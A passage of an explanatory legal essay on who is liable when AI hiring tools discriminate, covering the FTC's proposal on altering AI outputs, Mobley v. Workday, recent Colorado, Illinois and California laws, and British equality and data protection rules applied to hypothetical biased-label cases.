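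A second objection is that bias correction is a kind of deception. An executive order of December 2025 required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when that law overrides state rules that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement in July. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company that steered its system towards a goal users did not expect would be deceiving them, even if the goal was to comply with anti-discrimination law. According to another law firm, Steptoe, the proposal offers one way to satisfy both sets of rules, which is to disclose the steering clearly and persistently.

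Under the proposal, a regulator that relied on the recorded labels in the reviewer case might treat a correction as a distortion even though it brought the scores closer to the truth. The FTC's concern is more persuasive in the college case, where quietly raising group B's scores would mislead the employer.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the proposal would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate, contrary to the First Amendment, and that the FTC has no power to override state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

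### Mobley v. Workday: when the developer answers

Title VII and the related federal laws mainly bind employers. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of whether a company that sells hiring software can also be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used its software and had received only rejections, some within hours.

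The federal laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, let the case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company was an agent of its customers. The law firm Akin explains that it was plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the court wanted to avoid a gap in liability. The EEOC had supported the agent theory before the change of policy. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case now depends on disparate impact.

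Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Workday trains its tools on data on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces existing biases. Workday denies this and says that its tools assess qualifications and that customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 Judge Lin kept claims under California law in the case. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) attributes this decision to the allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from that state. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants.

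Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that the features learned from different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

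That last point is a fair criticism of individual stories as evidence, since most applicants for any job hear nothing back, but it does not show that the features are harmless. A better test would compare how applicants from different groups fared at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the available data did not include it. Sensitive information is often missing, and here its absence favours the defendant.

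Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate or whether Workday acted as an agent. The age claim has a further weakness because two federal appeals courts, covering states including Illinois and Florida, have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Judge Lin ruled that applicants can, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

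If the theory succeeds, liability in the hiring case will depend on what the supermarket chain delegated. A software company whose tool rejects applicants automatically could be the chain's agent. One that only supplies a score for a manager to consider would have a better defence. The recruitment agency would be liable for discrimination by its own reviewers while it was filling jobs for employers, because Title VII covers employment agencies. But selling the old files as a dataset does not make it the agent of every company that later uses a model trained on them.

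### Colorado, Illinois and California

Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower act that drops this duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

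Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education, insurance, health care and public services. The developer must tell each deployer about the system's intended uses, known limitations, significant updates and, as far as it knows, the categories of training data. The deployer must tell people that it uses the system. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must explain the system's role and how to ask for more information. The person can then have incorrect personal data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider the decision.

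None of this obliges anyone to correct biased training data. The right to correction also excludes opinions, predictions and scores. A B applicant could have a missing certificate added to the file. But a reviewer's verdict of "unsuitable" is probably an opinion, so even an applicant who knew about the false label could not use this right to change it.

The act goes further on liability. If a system contributes to discrimination that existing state law forbids, a court must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's part in the discrimination. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or agreed. Contract terms that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other are generally void, so the software company could not use its standard terms to make the supermarket chain pay the full cost. Only the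 state's attorney general can enforce the duties to inform people, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. An applicant can still sue under the older anti-discrimination law.

Illinois House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also forbids employers to use postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. The law creates no separate duties for developers.

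California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They define an employer's agent broadly enough to include a company that screens applicants on its behalf, so they can apply to a developer on much the same theory as in *Mobley*. Evidence that a company tested for bias, and of how it responded to the results, can count in its favour, while a lack of testing can count against it. This gives developers a practical reason to test, which Colorado's law does not.

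| Law | Developer | Deployer | Data supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Must document the system; shares liability by fault | Must notify and explain; shares liability by fault | Probably not covered |
| Illinois, since January 2026 | No separate duties | Liable for discriminatory effects; must notify | Not covered |
| California, since October 2025 | Liable if it acts as the employer's agent | Liable; must keep records | Not covered unless it also acts as an agent |

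Colorado's law comes closest to covering the recruitment agency. Anyone who makes a component intended for use in a covered system counts as a developer, and a labelled dataset sold for training hiring models might qualify as a component. But the act excludes databases from the technology it regulates, and training data shape a model but are not necessarily part of the finished product. If the agency falls outside the act, the rule on sharing fault covers only the two companies that did not make the 200 mistakes, and the software company would have to recover its losses under its contract with the agency.

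In several states, using an automated system is also no defence to a discrimination claim. Colorado's act contains this rule, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law has had a similar one since October 2026.

### Britain: positive action and the limits of a threshold

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination much as EU law does. An employer can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but can justify direct discrimination only if it is based on age. Setting a threshold of 0.50 for group A and 0.30 for group B is therefore likely to be unlawful unless an exception applies.

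The Equality Act 2010 allows two kinds of positive action. Section 158 lets an organisation take proportionate steps to help a disadvantaged or under-represented group, for example by encouraging applications or offering training. Section 159, which covers recruitment and promotion, is much narrower. An employer may prefer a candidate from such a group only if that candidate is as qualified as the other, and the employer may not have a policy of preferring the group automatically.

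Cheshire Police relied on this tie-break rule when it treated 127 candidates who had passed its selection process as equally qualified and gave priority to those from under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force turned down, brought a claim. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated, because the candidates were not in fact equally qualified and setting a low pass mark did not make them so.

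A lower threshold in the college case would fail for the same reason, since it would favour some less qualified applicants. In the reviewer case the employer could argue, as under EU law, that applicants at the two cut-offs are equally qualified, but a fixed threshold would still apply automatically to everyone in group B. However, the Act lets employers treat disabled people more favourably than others, so an employer could lawfully set a lower threshold for disabled applicants.

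### British guidance at each stage of development

Data protection law adds a duty to process personal data fairly and accurately. Britain's regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office, and the ICO (2023) has published advice on fairness for each stage of an AI system's life. The stages most relevant to biased records are these:

- **Defining the problem.** The developer should check whether the target is something it can observe or only a stand-in, such as performance reviews for being a "good employee", and whether the measurement is less accurate for some groups.
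- **Collecting data.** An organisation that obtains a dataset from someone else should assess it for bias as carefully as if it had collected the data itself. It should ask the supplier about collection methods and known biases.
- **Labelling.** Where recruiters have marked some groups down, the remedies include new labelling instructions, training for the staff and checks that they follow the instructions.
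- **Preparing the data.** The developer can remove suspect examples, collect more data on under-represented groups, reweigh the records or change labels.
- **Training.** The developer can add a fairness measure to the objective, and should weigh any loss of accuracy.

The ICO accepts both correcting the data and compensating for its faults, and does not rank one above the other. It also warns that having more data does not make up for poor data. If an organisation buys a finished model and cannot see the training data, the ICO suggests adjusting the outputs or, if that is not enough, negotiating contract terms that deal with the risk.

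This last suggestion could put the supermarket chain in breach of the Equality Act, because the best-known ways of adjusting outputs treat applicants differently according to group. The ICO states that its guidance does not cover equality law and refers readers to the Equality and Human Rights Commission. A chain that read only the data protection guidance could adopt a group-specific threshold in good faith and then face a claim from applicants in group A. It would do better to use its bargaining power, if it has any, to have the labels corrected.

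UK data protection law applies to the recruitment agency, whereas the American state laws mostly do not. Because the agency decides how to use applicants' personal data, it has its own duties of fairness and accuracy. The ICO advises that training labels should meet the accuracy principle. The agency could argue that the label "unsuitable" accurately records an opinion, but that defence is weaker if it sells the label to developers as a fact.

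### The 2026 parliamentary report on liability

Under the Equality Act, the supermarket chain is the obvious defendant. The Act can also make both an employer and its agent liable for what the agent does with the employer's authority, so a British tribunal could face the same question as the court in *Mobley*. Someone who knowingly helps another to discriminate can be liable as well. A software company or data supplier that never looked for bias might avoid liability under that rule because it did not know it was helping to discriminate.

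*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing protections. The committee concluded that AI developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. It called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for organisations that damage people's rights.

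Colorado's ban on shifting liability by contract is one way to act on the committee's complaint. A British version could also cover data suppliers, since the organisation whose staff apply the labels is best able to prevent false ones. The committee's proposals are only recommendations for now, so a supermarket chain buying hiring software in Britain still has to protect itself by contract.
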